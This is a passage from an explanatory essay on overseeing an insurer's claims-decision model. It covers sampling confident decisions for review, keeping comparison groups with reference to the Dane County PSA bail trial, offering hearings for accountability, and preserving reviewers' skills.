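Staff change too, so the insurer should test new reviewers on the same closed cases as their predecessors. If a flood brings claims unlike any in the past data, the model may give high probabilities to wrong answers much more often than before. The insurer should then send more claims to people until it has checked the model's probabilities against the new outcomes.

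Small random samples can reveal changes nobody has noticed. Reviewing 5 per cent of the claims the model is confident about would cost $400 per 1,000 claims, and would sometimes turn up a fact the model never received. To check that reviews still help, the insurer could also leave a few uncertain claims unreviewed, provided it can reverse any errors later.

Dane County gave up its comparison group early. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would provide the PSA score for all eligible defendants in custody, after two and a half years of providing it for half of them. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarised the trial's final report four years later. Before a trial starts, an agency can decide which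 results would lead it to keep, change or drop the system, and then keep a comparison group until it has those results.

### What the sum leaves out

The insurer's calculation covers the cost of errors and reviews, but a person whose claim fails may also want someone to be accountable for the decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a set of slides on the bail trial, Imai (2025) gives accountability as a reason people still make important decisions even when they don't make them especially well. People may also have a right to be heard, regardless of how often a hearing changes the result.

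It is hard to put a fair price on accountability or the chance to be heard, so an organisation can treat them as requirements and compare only the arrangements that meet them. The insurer could let the model decide the claims it is confident about, make a named manager responsible for the results, and offer everyone it refuses a hearing with someone who can change the decision. Fifty hearings at $40 each would add $2,000 to the insurer's costs. Finding few errors would not be enough reason to cancel the hearings, because they also give people a chance to be heard.

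The sum also leaves out changes in people's skills. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments they collected don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Reviewers who see only uncertain claims may forget what an ordinary one looks like, and the insurer will need that knowledge if the model fails for a week. The insurer could give them some ordinary claims to decide without the model and count that time as part of the cost of using the model.
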